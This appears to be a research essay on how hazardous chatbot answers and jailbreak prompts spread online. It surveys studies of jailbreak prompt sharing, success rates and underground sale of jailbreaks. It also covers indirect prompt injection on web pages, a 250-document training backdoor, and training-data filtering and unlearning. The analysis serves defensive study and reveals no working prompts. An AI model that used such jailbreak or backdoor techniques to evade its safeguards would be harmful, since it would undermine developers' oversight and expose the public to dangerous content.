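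Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter also missed many harmful conversations within its own categories, and they used such messages to build a deliberately hard test. A newer version of the filter scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect and both missed harms and false alarms lower the score. Even though the test was hard, the true share of harmful conversations was probably above 5%.

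In SHARECHAT, whether Claude or Grok had the higher share of flagged replies depended on the filter. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of Grok's, while OpenAI's filter flagged 3.1% of Claude's and 6.3% of Grok's. The Claude sample had only 946 conversations. These rates are reasonable measures of how unpleasant the conversations are, but not of how much hazardous information they contain.

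SHARECHAT and LMSYS-Chat-1M were both cleaned somewhat before release, but for privacy. Yan and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. Zheng and colleagues tried to leave out conversations that identified people, but kept unsafe conversations so that other researchers could study them. This was a sensible reason, and their dataset did help people build better filters, but any hazardous answers it contained in 2023 also went to everyone who downloaded it.

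### Taking a conversation down

Suppose a man shares a conversation containing his family's secret plum jam recipe and regrets it a month later. He can start by unsharing it, which disables the link. In Claude, he can do this from the privacy settings, according to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*. If he also published an artifact (a document or small app made inside Claude), he has to unpublish it separately.

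Unsharing the page does not remove its address from Google's search results. The man cannot ask Google to drop a page on Anthropic's website, so Anthropic has to do that. Google says that website owners decide what it may index and that it follows their instructions.

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask search engines not to open certain pages, and it can put a noindex tag on a page to ask them not to list it. These requests can conflict, because a search engine has to open the page to read the tag. Claude's shared conversations had both when Search Engine Journal checked them on 27 July 2026. Google could therefore find a page's address through a link on another site and list it without ever reading the noindex tag.

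Search Engine Journal could not establish whether the noindex tag was there when Google first found the pages, so it is uncertain whether this conflict caused the exposure. But the conflict matters to anyone who has to remove hazardous text quickly, because blocking crawlers does not remove pages that Google has already listed and can stop Google from reading the noindex tag that would remove them. It is better to let the crawler read the tag, or to take the page down.

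The jam recipe may also be in the Wayback Machine, which neither Anthropic nor Google controls. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, told Digital Digging in August 2025 that he had received no large-scale request to exclude ChatGPT's shared conversations. He said the archive would probably honour such a request from OpenAI, which he regarded as the rights holder.

The archive still held 110,000 conversations at that point, partly because nobody with the authority to request their removal had done so. This undercuts Digital Digging's own remark that nothing truly disappears from the internet. A removal request could also cover every shared conversation at once, so OpenAI would not have to read them to find the dangerous ones. But historians and safety researchers would lose the harmless ones too.

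Even a complete exclusion would not remove copies that people had already taken from the archive. Yan and colleagues found their links there and released the conversations as a separate dataset. Its licence limits it to research and forbids attempts to identify people, but it cannot delete copies that others have downloaded. The researcher who scraped nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from Google's listings also has a copy, which OpenAI cannot remove by changing its own website.

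404 Media's report revealed the file, so somebody could ask that researcher to delete it. But people can't request the deletion of copies they don't know about. If the man's neighbour copied the recipe onto a card while it was public, the man would not know whom to ask.

Taking the page down early still helps, because each day it stays up gives people and crawlers another chance to copy it. Once someone has used the information, removing the page only keeps it from others who haven't seen it.

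### Many web pages disappear anyway

Material posted online can disappear. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Pages disappear when websites close, when companies redesign them, or when people stop paying for hosting. A hazardous transcript on a small forum could easily vanish without anyone trying to remove it.

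Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, studied text planted on web pages to instruct AI systems. They started with 9,676 pages that contained such text in October 2025 and looked up older versions in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived version from three months earlier, 93% already had the planted text. The figure was 77% for versions from six months earlier and 66% for versions from a year earlier.

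Khodayari and colleagues call the text highly durable, but their study included only text that had survived. If people had planted text on 1,000 pages a year earlier and 900 of those pages had since lost it, the study would have included only the other 100, and all of them would have looked durable. The percentages therefore measure how old the surviving text was, not how likely new text is to survive.

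In January 2026, the researchers in the same study revisited pages where the planted text had been part of the ordinary content. After roughly three months, the text was gone in about 34% of cases, for example because a job advertisement had closed or someone had edited the page. A few of the pages may have hidden the text from the automated browser, though the researchers checked by hand. This loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that text on the web is permanent.

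Neither measurement is about chatbot transcripts. The planted text was often in parts of a page that visitors never see, so the website's owner had little reason to remove it, whereas moderators may delete a post about explosives within the hour. Shared conversations are also unusually easy to remove in bulk, because an AI company could take down all those on its website with a single decision.

The study's use of the archive is perhaps more relevant to permanence than its headline result. The researchers found an archived version close to the date they wanted for between 89% and 95% of the pages. A large public web crawl had already found these pages, so an obscure page is probably less likely to be in the archive. Still, when a well-linked page disappears from its own website, there is a good chance that a copy remains elsewhere.

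A transcript also lasts longer when there are several copies. If each of five copies has a 40% chance of disappearing within ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all five disappear is about 1%. In practice, copies often disappear together. For example, five posts on the same forum will all vanish if it closes. Survival therefore depends on how many separate people and organisations hold a copy, which the number of web addresses does not reliably indicate.

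### What nobody has counted

Researchers have done very little to measure how hazardous outputs spread. They have tracked jailbreak prompts in some detail, but the number of prompts in circulation does not show how many answers people saved or where they put them. The share-link reports count conversations of every kind, and the datasets' toxicity rates mostly measure something other than hazardous information.

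A useful study would start with a set of answers that experts had judged both correct and dangerous, then look for copies over a year or more. It would record how many separate holders had copies, how long each public copy lasted, and whether an ordinary search could find it. It would also need to measure how many people read the copies, which may be possible for one service because the SHARECHAT data include view and share counts for Perplexity conversations. Copies in private messages and personal files would remain hidden, so the study could only produce minimum estimates.

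Such a study would be awkward to publish. A list of surviving hazardous transcripts and their locations would be what Bostrom called an attention hazard, since it would save an adversary the search. Digital Digging faced a small version of this problem and chose not to print the archive addresses of the conversations it wrote about. Researchers could publish only the totals, but others would then find the totals hard to check.

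## How jailbreak prompts spread and let others repeat a disclosure

A leaked answer remains usable after the model is patched, but it covers only one topic and includes any mistakes the model made. A leaked jailbreak prompt can produce new answers, including on subjects its inventor never considered, but only while it still works on some available model.

Some jailbreak prompts work for only one request, while general-purpose prompts work for many. A person who copies a general-purpose prompt doesn't need to understand why it works.

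A working prompt also gives the user live assistance, and if it works on a newer model, the answer may be better than the one that first leaked. But models vary their answers, so a second person may get a worse one. The developer of a hosted model can also see the conversation and suspend the account, whereas someone who reads a transcript on a public website has no contact with the developer.

Available models include open-weight models that people have downloaded. A prompt that works on a downloaded copy will keep working for as long as the owner keeps that copy.

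### The first year of shared prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the baseline study of how jailbreak prompts circulate. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources that included Reddit forums, invitation-only Discord chats, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. They classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the posters' own labels.

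Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The busiest account posted 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of prompts with similar wording, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues measured how many characters would have to change to turn one prompt into another, then used software to group the close matches.

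More than 90% of the clusters contained fewer than nine jailbreak prompts. On average, these clusters reached two sources and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones reached seven sources and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people pass on prompts that work and drop the rest. That is plausible, but larger clusters would tend to appear in more places and over a longer period even if people shared prompts at random.

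A prompt's popularity was a poor guide to whether it worked. On GPT-3.5, 129 prompts from the smaller clusters succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 69% for prompts from the 11 largest clusters. Sixteen of the 129 worked more than 95% of the time, and a developer who watched only for popular prompts would have missed them.

These rates need careful interpretation because the test questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, including legal opinions and political lobbying. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. The jailbreak prompts made a much larger difference for questions about illegal activity, raising the share answered from 5% to 52%.

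Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. A developer who watched those platforms might have had about three weeks' warning before a prompt reached a wider audience. But this pattern was changing during the study. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts, and some of the newer clusters appeared only on websites.

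One highly effective jailbreak prompt stayed online for more than 240 days. It was the oldest of five that succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers measured those success rates on March 2023 versions of the models, so their results don't show that the prompt kept working as OpenAI updated them.

Many of the prompts stopped working. The average success rate for the largest clusters fell from 67% on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 10% on the November version. Three of the less popular prompts still worked more than 80% of the time.

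### How fast prompts change

If new jailbreaks are mostly variations on old ones, a classifier trained on the old ones should recognise many of the new ones. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, dated February to December 2023. These data come from the same year as the baseline and include some of the same prompts.

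A classifier trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, without new labels from people, cut the share it missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%. For this comparison, the classifier was set to flag only one ordinary request in a thousand by mistake.

Piet and colleagues concluded that general-purpose prompts change slowly enough for this kind of retraining to keep up. But their test was easier than real conditions in some ways. They included only human-written prompts that worked in a single message, and they assumed that nobody was trying to fool the classifier.

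The data also provide little information about how often people used each prompt. For part of the dataset, the researchers used archived snapshots of a defunct website where users had voted on prompts. They randomly sampled prompts for each day, favouring those with more votes. Votes are a reasonable stand-in for popularity, but people may use a prompt every day without voting for it, or vote for one they never use again.

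The two teams disagree about the quality of the 2023 data. Shen and colleagues had three people check a sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues call the labels inaccurate and redid many of them by hand. This may be partly because they wanted a narrower category, general-purpose jailbreaks, and had to add a harmful request to some prompts that lacked one. The 1,405 figure is probably best read as a count of prompts that people presented as jailbreaks, and the number a stranger could have used may be much lower.

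### Prompts from 2025

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) used software to collect prompts from public, English-language sources between January and May 2025. Of the 198 distinct prompts they found, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% from security forums.

These percentages show where the software found jailbreak prompts, which may not be where the prompts began. A prompt that someone wrote in a private chat and later posted on Discord would count as a Discord prompt. The software also monitored X but found none of the 198 prompts there, which could mean that people don't share prompts on X or that the software was bad at finding them. The paper's diagrams of prompts moving between platforms are hypothetical examples. The researchers designed the system to follow prompts over time but haven't yet published results from doing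 so.

The researchers tried the prompts on five Claude models and four OpenAI models, altering each prompt in 71 ways. Only 2.0% of attempts produced clearly harmful content. The models refused outright 53% of the time, and most of the remaining answers were ambiguous or only partly complied. The success rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Another table in the paper gives seemingly contradictory success rates of 11% to 17%. That table covers 22,152 tests, exactly one ninth of the 199,368 that the researchers ran on the nine models. It may count a test as successful if the jailbreak worked on any of the nine models, but this is a guess. If so, the higher rates are more relevant to someone who can try one prompt on several chatbots and needs only one to answer.

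It therefore matters whether the same prompt works on different companies' models. The paper's conclusion gives 16.9% as the share of attacks that do, but in the results, this figure refers to alterations: about 12 of the 71 had some success on both companies' models. It doesn't measure what share of the original prompts would work on both.

A 2% success rate is also far below the 69% that Shen and colleagues found on GPT-3.5. The models of 2025 were probably harder to jailbreak, but the tests differed too. Shen and colleagues used the prompts as people had shared them, whereas Gasmi and colleagues averaged over 71 altered versions, and some alterations may have ruined prompts that had worked. An average can also be low even when a few prompts are very effective, and the jailbreak NBC tested in 2025 shows that such prompts still existed.

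### Whether jailbreaks are getting more elaborate

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) found little sign of the arms race people often describe, in which jailbreaks grow more sophisticated as defences improve. The study analysed a sample of about 104,000 conversations from a pool of 2.2 million, drawn from six datasets including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its measures of complexity included length, variety of vocabulary and how far software could compress the text.

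By nearly all of these measures, jailbreaks were about as complex as ordinary conversations. Over time, users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic, and the models' answers became less toxic. The researchers suggest there may be a practical limit to how elaborate a jailbreak most people will write.

However, they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic. This measure has the same weakness as the toxicity rates for the chat datasets, so the finding may not apply to hazardous information.

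The evidence that answers became safer is also weaker than 2.2 million conversations would suggest. Only WildChat covered a long enough period to show a trend, and nearly all of the fall in toxicity happened in June 2023, around the time OpenAI updated its models. Toxicity then stayed roughly level, with a slight rise in the final month, so the fall looks like the result of one successful update rather than steady improvement.

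Later results are mixed. Gasmi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often against OpenAI's newer models than its older ones, but more often against Anthropic's newer models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that testers could still jailbreak every leading model, though some jailbreaks that had taken 10 minutes now took seven hours.

The claim of stable complexity also appears to conflict with the 2023 baseline, in which Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts were on average one and a half times as long as ordinary ones and grew longer during the year. Both findings could be right, because Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people had written to share, whereas Creo and colleagues studied what people typed to chatbots, mostly without meaning to share it. A small group of enthusiasts could be writing longer and longer prompts while other people's prompts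 stay about the same. Longer prompts also weren't clearly more successful.

Copying also lets people without much skill use complex prompts, since a thousand words are as easy to paste as ten. Creo and colleagues warn that researchers might publish jailbreaks too sophisticated for most people to invent, which laypeople could then copy.

### Keeping prompts private and selling them

People who want a jailbreak prompt to keep working have a reason not to share it widely. Shen and colleagues found one cluster of prompts that started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The prompts spread slowly because users had asked each other in the comments not to post them publicly in case someone noticed. This secrecy kept the prompts from most potential users as well as from OpenAI.

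Studies of public forums can't show how common the most serious jailbreak prompts are. Gasmi and colleagues scored each prompt for risk, and none reached their highest category. They suggest that the most serious prompts stay in private or criminal circles. That may be true, but they would have found the same result if such prompts were rare.

Selling access is another way to keep a prompt private. Shen and colleagues noticed people packaging a prompt with a model and offering the combination as a service. Customers get answers without seeing the prompt, so they can't pass it on. If the developer blocks the prompt, every customer loses access at once, unless the seller finds a replacement.

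Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for the effects of paid services, often described as jailbroken models, in a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Sellers advertised these services on most of the major forums until late 2024, but users seldom discussed their quality. The researchers concluded that people had overstated the services' role in teaching hacking, partly because beginners also join these forums for company and status. Low-skilled users found ready-made scripts more useful than AI coding tools.

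This is good evidence about ordinary cybercrime, where ready-made tools are plentiful, but weaker evidence about fields where a beginner can't download something that already works.

Some people do without jailbreak prompts by using "uncensored" models, which lack the usual refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a search of 16,106 listings on three underground forums that found only 32 relevant ones. Twenty promoted applications based on such models, and in the other 12, users explained how to build similar applications on their own computers. Patches to ChatGPT or Claude don't affect people who use uncensored models, though how much this matters depends on how capable those models are.

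Security companies report that the trade continued into 2026. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes underground discussion of alleged jailbreaks for two Claude models released on 9 June 2026, and offers of jailbreaks for older ones. Sellers can advertise jailbreaks that don't work, and Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, recalls that many of the prompts in early circulation were unverified and often failed. ZeroFox and Bitsight both sell information about threats, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

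Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence firm Open Measures, told IT Brew for *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people now use separate platforms to discover jailbreaks, develop them together and sell them. He thought X served mainly to advertise and to direct people elsewhere, but described this as his own impression and not a result from the data.

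### When a forum closes

On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned a jailbreaking forum that had more than 229,000 members. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, members received no warning, and Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. X had also announced new terms prohibiting jailbreaking from 15 January 2026.

Far fewer people wrote jailbreaks than belonged to the forum. When Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023, it had about 13,500 members, but they found jailbreak prompts from only 183 accounts. If the proportions were similar in 2025, nearly everyone who lost access was a reader. A few thousand contributors could easily regroup elsewhere, but casual readers who came across the forum through Reddit might not follow them.

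Readers also lost the comments under shared jailbreaks. In 2023, these were often about whether the prompts worked, which would have saved newcomers from trying many that didn't.

There is very little evidence about whether the banned forum's members moved elsewhere or stopped jailbreaking. PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling up with displaced users, but it gave no numbers and published the story within hours of the ban, too early to tell whether people would stay. Later reports of underground activity show that jailbreaking continued, but they don't identify former members of the forum.

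*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 137,154 posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, can't settle the question either. It found that posts about using and adopting ChatGPT declined as a share of the total. That broad group includes discussion of jailbreaking, which could have grown even as the group shrank. The data also end on 30 November 2025, almost three weeks before the ban. Even if discussion of jailbreaking declined on the main forum, people may have moved to the specialist one, which grew about seventeenfold between 2023 and its closure.

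The closest comparison is an earlier Reddit ban on an unrelated community. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examines Voat, a site similar to Reddit, around the time of that ban in September 2018. In five of the seven datasets, the pattern of who interacted with whom changed within three months of the ban. Average toxicity did not show a similar change. The timing suggests that some users moved to Voat and changed how people interacted there, but the measure doesn't show how many stayed on Reddit or gave up. People who share a political cause may also have stronger reasons to stay together than people who want a chatbot to answer a question.

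Researchers could study the effect of the jailbreaking forum's ban by comparing how many accounts posted its distinctive prompts on other platforms before and after the ban. They would miss anything that moved into private chats, where developers would also have the most trouble seeing new prompts. The ban may therefore have made jailbreaks harder for casual users to find while giving committed users more time to use them before developers patched them.

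## How disclosed text returns to AI systems

A hazardous answer published online can return to an AI system in three ways. A company may train a later model on the page. A model with web search may read the page while answering a question. Or a user may paste the text into a conversation and ask the model to explain or correct it.

The plum jam recipe that a man shared by mistake could return to an AI system in any of these ways. If a crawler stores the page before he takes it down, a model released a year later may have learned from it. While the page is up, a chatbot with web search may find it the same evening. Even if every online copy has gone, the neighbour who copied the recipe onto a card can type it into any chatbot to ask why her jam won't set.

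### From a web page to a training set

A crawler can store a page only if it finds the address, the website doesn't block it, and the text is there when it visits. Many sites now block AI crawlers. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, had chosen to do so.

That figure comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Some opponents of AI run tools that feed crawlers false or meaningless text, to waste the crawlers' time or damage the models. The researchers also checked whether this text had reached Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies several widely used training datasets. They identified eight web addresses that Reddit users had described as serving such text, then downloaded the archived pages and searched them for it.

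Text from three of the eight addresses had reached the archive. Common Crawl captured those three 704 times between January and June 2026 and stored 564 distinct documents. The other five yielded nothing. One blocked AI crawlers, one returned only rate-limit messages, and one assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so the archive stored the page without it. Another served ordinary blog pages, and Common Crawl had no record of the last.

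The same kinds of accident could decide whether a transcript gets into the archive, but its chances can't be estimated from three successes out of eight. The tools' own developers ran all three successful addresses, and one of these, an endless maze of linked pages, accounted for 511 of the 704 captures, whereas a transcript is usually a single page. But a crawler may find a transcript on a busy forum more easily than an obscure trap. A page missing from Common Crawl may also still have been collected, because AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish what they store.

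Cleaning may then remove a stored page. Dataset builders typically extract the main text, identify its language, apply quality rules and remove near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues ran several kinds of text through reconstructions of the cleaning steps used for three public datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. One sample came from Poison Fountain, a tool that serves fluent technical writing with deliberate errors.

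| Type of text | Share surviving FineWeb's steps | C4's steps | DCLM's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Uncleaned Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The cleaning steps filtered text mostly by its format. When the researchers built their own trap and removed the full stops from the ends of its paragraphs, the share of its text that passed FineWeb's steps fell from 91.9% to 16.4%. Most of the removed Poison Fountain text broke a rule that most words must contain a letter, and genuine documentation broke that rule even more often. About 70% of the Poison Fountain text documents the researchers checked by hand contained a defect, but none of the three sets of steps removed text for being wrong.

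Filtering might remove a transcript full of quantities and symbols from a training set but keep one written in tidy paragraphs, including its mistakes. Reposting a transcript may also do more to keep it online than to get it into a training set, since removing near-duplicates can reduce 50 copies to one.

The researchers then searched the released FineWeb dataset for the 36 maze pages that two crawls had captured. They found one, among more than 443 million documents from those crawls. They did not train a model on any of this text, so the study can't show what a model would have learned from it.

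### Transcripts that a later model learned from

Anthropic described a case of such learning in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on the model's testing). In an earlier experiment, Anthropic researchers had placed a model in a fictional setting where a chicken company called Jones Foods was involved in training it. They published the transcripts, and about 150,000 of them ended up in Opus 4's training data without the instructions that explained the fiction.

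An early version of Opus 4 then sometimes treated the fiction as real, mostly when a prompt used the experiment's distinctive format or was about animal welfare. Further training largely removed this behavior.

Anthropic has since added canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. A canary string is a unique code that lets dataset builders recognise a document and leave it out. It works only if the publisher adds it and the builder looks for it. Someone who posts a jailbroken answer on a forum has little reason to add one.

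The many Jones Foods transcripts contained fiction, not weapons instructions. Anthropic thinks their number and unusual format contributed to the effect, so a single leaked answer would probably affect a model much less. Still, a few hundred documents can sometimes change a model. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 documents created a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. But a backdoor is probably much easier to learn than a long technical procedure.

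A hazardous transcript would also be difficult to trace into a later model, because the correct facts in it usually appear in scientific papers too, and a model that knows them may have learned them there. Jones Foods was easier to trace because it was invented, so the model could hardly have learned the story except from material about the experiment. A distinctive mistake in a hazardous transcript would be better evidence than a correct fact if a later model repeated it. Neither Anthropic nor Zhang and colleagues traced a real hazardous transcript into a later model, so whether any model has learned from one is still unknown.

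### Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data

A developer can also filter hazardous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

The researchers' filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from texts on risky biology. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total.

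The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Someone could have scored 46% on the standard questions by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing at random, so the researchers made harder versions. On one of these, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

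More impressively, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning, the further training that anyone can do on a model they have downloaded. Their resistance was still substantial after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out of their original training data. Earlier defences usually failed within several hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the biology dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Leaked answers that survive online could in principle supply some of that text, but error-prone transcripts would be a poor substitute for scientific papers.

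A filter that drops whole documents can also miss short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Such a filter could similarly miss two lines of a dangerous transcript quoted in a news story.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this set back the learning of medicine as much as cutting training computation by a factor of about 7,000. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of roughly 30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that bigger models might learn from the few samples the filters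 miss.

Several AI companies say they filter their training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what it removed or how well its filter worked, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular transcript would get past a filter.

### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering training data limits what a model remembers, but the model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with an "open-book" exam. They had Claude write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, then gave their models each question together with its abstract. The filtered models, which had done badly from memory, did well when given the abstracts.

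The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer using the abstract, so the exam mainly tested whether a model could find a fact in a passage. The results don't show that a model without biological knowledge could find the wrong step in a long protocol, because the error isn't marked in the text. Such a model may be much better at explaining a pasted transcript than at correcting it.

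The same difficulty affects machine unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen the material. Retraining it without the material is the sure way to achieve this, but that is extremely expensive for a large model, so most methods adjust the existing weights to approximate the result.

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect unlearning would not stop a model from using forbidden knowledge. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer then removes everything the model knows about tigers. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, because it needs these concepts to understand other animals. A user can therefore describe a tiger in the prompt,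 and the model can reason about tigers again.

The paper has no experiments, and its argument depends on the model keeping enough related knowledge and reasoning well enough to use it. Later tests partly support the argument. *UIPE* (2025) reports that a small chat model could rebuild removed facts from related facts that the researchers had left in place. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more basic failure, in which changing only the prompt brought back some supposedly unlearned knowledge. In those cases, the unlearning had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it.

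*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) tested six unlearning methods on two small models, using facts about invented authors. All six methods made the models worse at using the removed facts when these were put back in the prompt. On one model, three of the methods pushed scores almost to zero, and some replies were gibberish. These results complicate the argument of Shumailov and colleagues, which implies that the models should have been able to use the facts.

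Peng and colleagues considered this a fault. For example, a company might have to remove someone's personal records from a model but still want the model to discuss them when that person supplies them. Extra training on using supplied facts correctly mostly fixed the problem, raising average scores for three of the methods from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on one model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the other. A developer worried about weapons might prefer not to fix it.

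O'Brien and colleagues deliberately produced a similar fault with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Filtered models with this extra training tended not to answer the open-book questions correctly, even though the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can do.

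### Web search and pasted text

When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes a query, a search service returns pages, and software adds their text to the prompt before the model answers. A transcript of the disclosure can return this way as soon as the service lists it, without any new training. It stops returning when the service can no longer find a copy, which may take longer than expected if a web archive has one.

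The open-book result may overstate this danger, because the researchers chose the right passage and gave it to the model. A real search can return nothing useful, or a page that presents errors as fact. The result may also understate the danger, since O'Brien and colleagues cite other research in which models often failed to behave safely once they had search tools.

They also argue that a model with a search tool probably gives limited uplift, because the user could have done the search themselves. Like other claims that information was already available, this argument is less convincing when the user needs the model to select and explain the information.

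A user who pastes text into a model doesn't need a search service. The text can come from a private file that no crawler reached, so removing the public copies doesn't prevent this. Pasting also addresses one of a transcript's main limitations, the lack of live assistance, because the user can continue the old conversation with a new model, perhaps a better one than the model that wrote the answer, if the new model doesn't refuse.

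### What a refusal depends on

A model may refuse to discuss a text that it could explain. A pasted transcript is part of the request, so it can trigger both refusal training and a classifier, even if the text is already public.

AI systems still have to recognise when disclosed text is dangerous. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, but expect such filters to have limits because the meaning of a query depends on its context. A forum moderator might paste a transcript to ask whether to delete it, and another user might paste the same transcript to ask which step is wrong. A model that refuses both is less useful to the moderator, but one that tries to tell them apart may have little evidence beyond what each user claims.

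Filtering a subject out of the training data could make it harder for a model to recognise dangerous text about that subject. In some research on toxic language, models that had seen less of it in training were harder to teach to respond properly to it. Rathi and Radford found the opposite with medicine, where their filtered models responded better to refusal training than the unfiltered one. But it is probably easier to tell medicine from other subjects than to tell a dangerous biology protocol from a harmless one.

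A refusal can also reveal information. Shumailov and colleagues point out that when a model rejects a particular recipe, a malicious user may learn that the recipe is harmful. This signal is weak because models also refuse plenty of text that is harmless or wrong.

Protections also depend on who runs the model. Anthropic says that some of its highest-stakes protections are separate from the model's behaviour, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out such protections and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind the closed ones. If that gap persists, someone with a saved transcript that a hosted model refuses to explain may have to wait only about a year to run an equally capable model themselves.

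## Earlier attempts to withhold or recall weapons knowledge

Governments and scientists have sometimes tried to stop dangerous technical information from being published, or to withdraw it after its release. In the best-known cases the information came out anyway, though it is much harder to tell whether harm followed.

### An article on the hydrogen bomb

In 1978 The Progressive, a small left-wing American magazine, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. He had a degree in economics, had taken five undergraduate science courses and held no security clearance. Over six months he visited weapons plants with official permission, interviewed employees and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors hoped that demystifying the weapons would make public debate about them more critical.

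The Progressive magazine sent drafts of an article about hydrogen bomb design to reviewers, and one reached a professor at MIT, who forwarded it to the Department of Energy. Officials asked the editors not to publish it. The editors refused, and the government went to court in March 1979 to block publication.

The two sides disagreed about whether the information was already public. An employee of a government laboratory swore for the defence that any competent physicist could have worked it out from published material. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore for the government that the central concepts did not appear in the public literature. The government also argued that facts that are harmless separately can become dangerous when combined.

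In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He found that Morland's article contained concepts he could not locate in print. He added that assembling even the public parts had taken skill, because Morland had to recognise what was relevant and ask the right questions. Warren did not regard the article as a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s who left a basic point out of an equation, an oversight no other physicist noticed for about a year.

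The judge stopped publication mainly because of what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that resulted from wrongly letting it publish.

Information kept coming out during the six months the injunction lasted. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of a government laboratory's library after officials had declassified it by mistake. Scientists at another laboratory complained that the government's court statements had confirmed that Morland's design was roughly correct, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. Then a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby wrote to a senator about what he had worked out, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter. The government abandoned the case once others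 had published, according to Middle Tennessee State University's online reference work on free-speech law.

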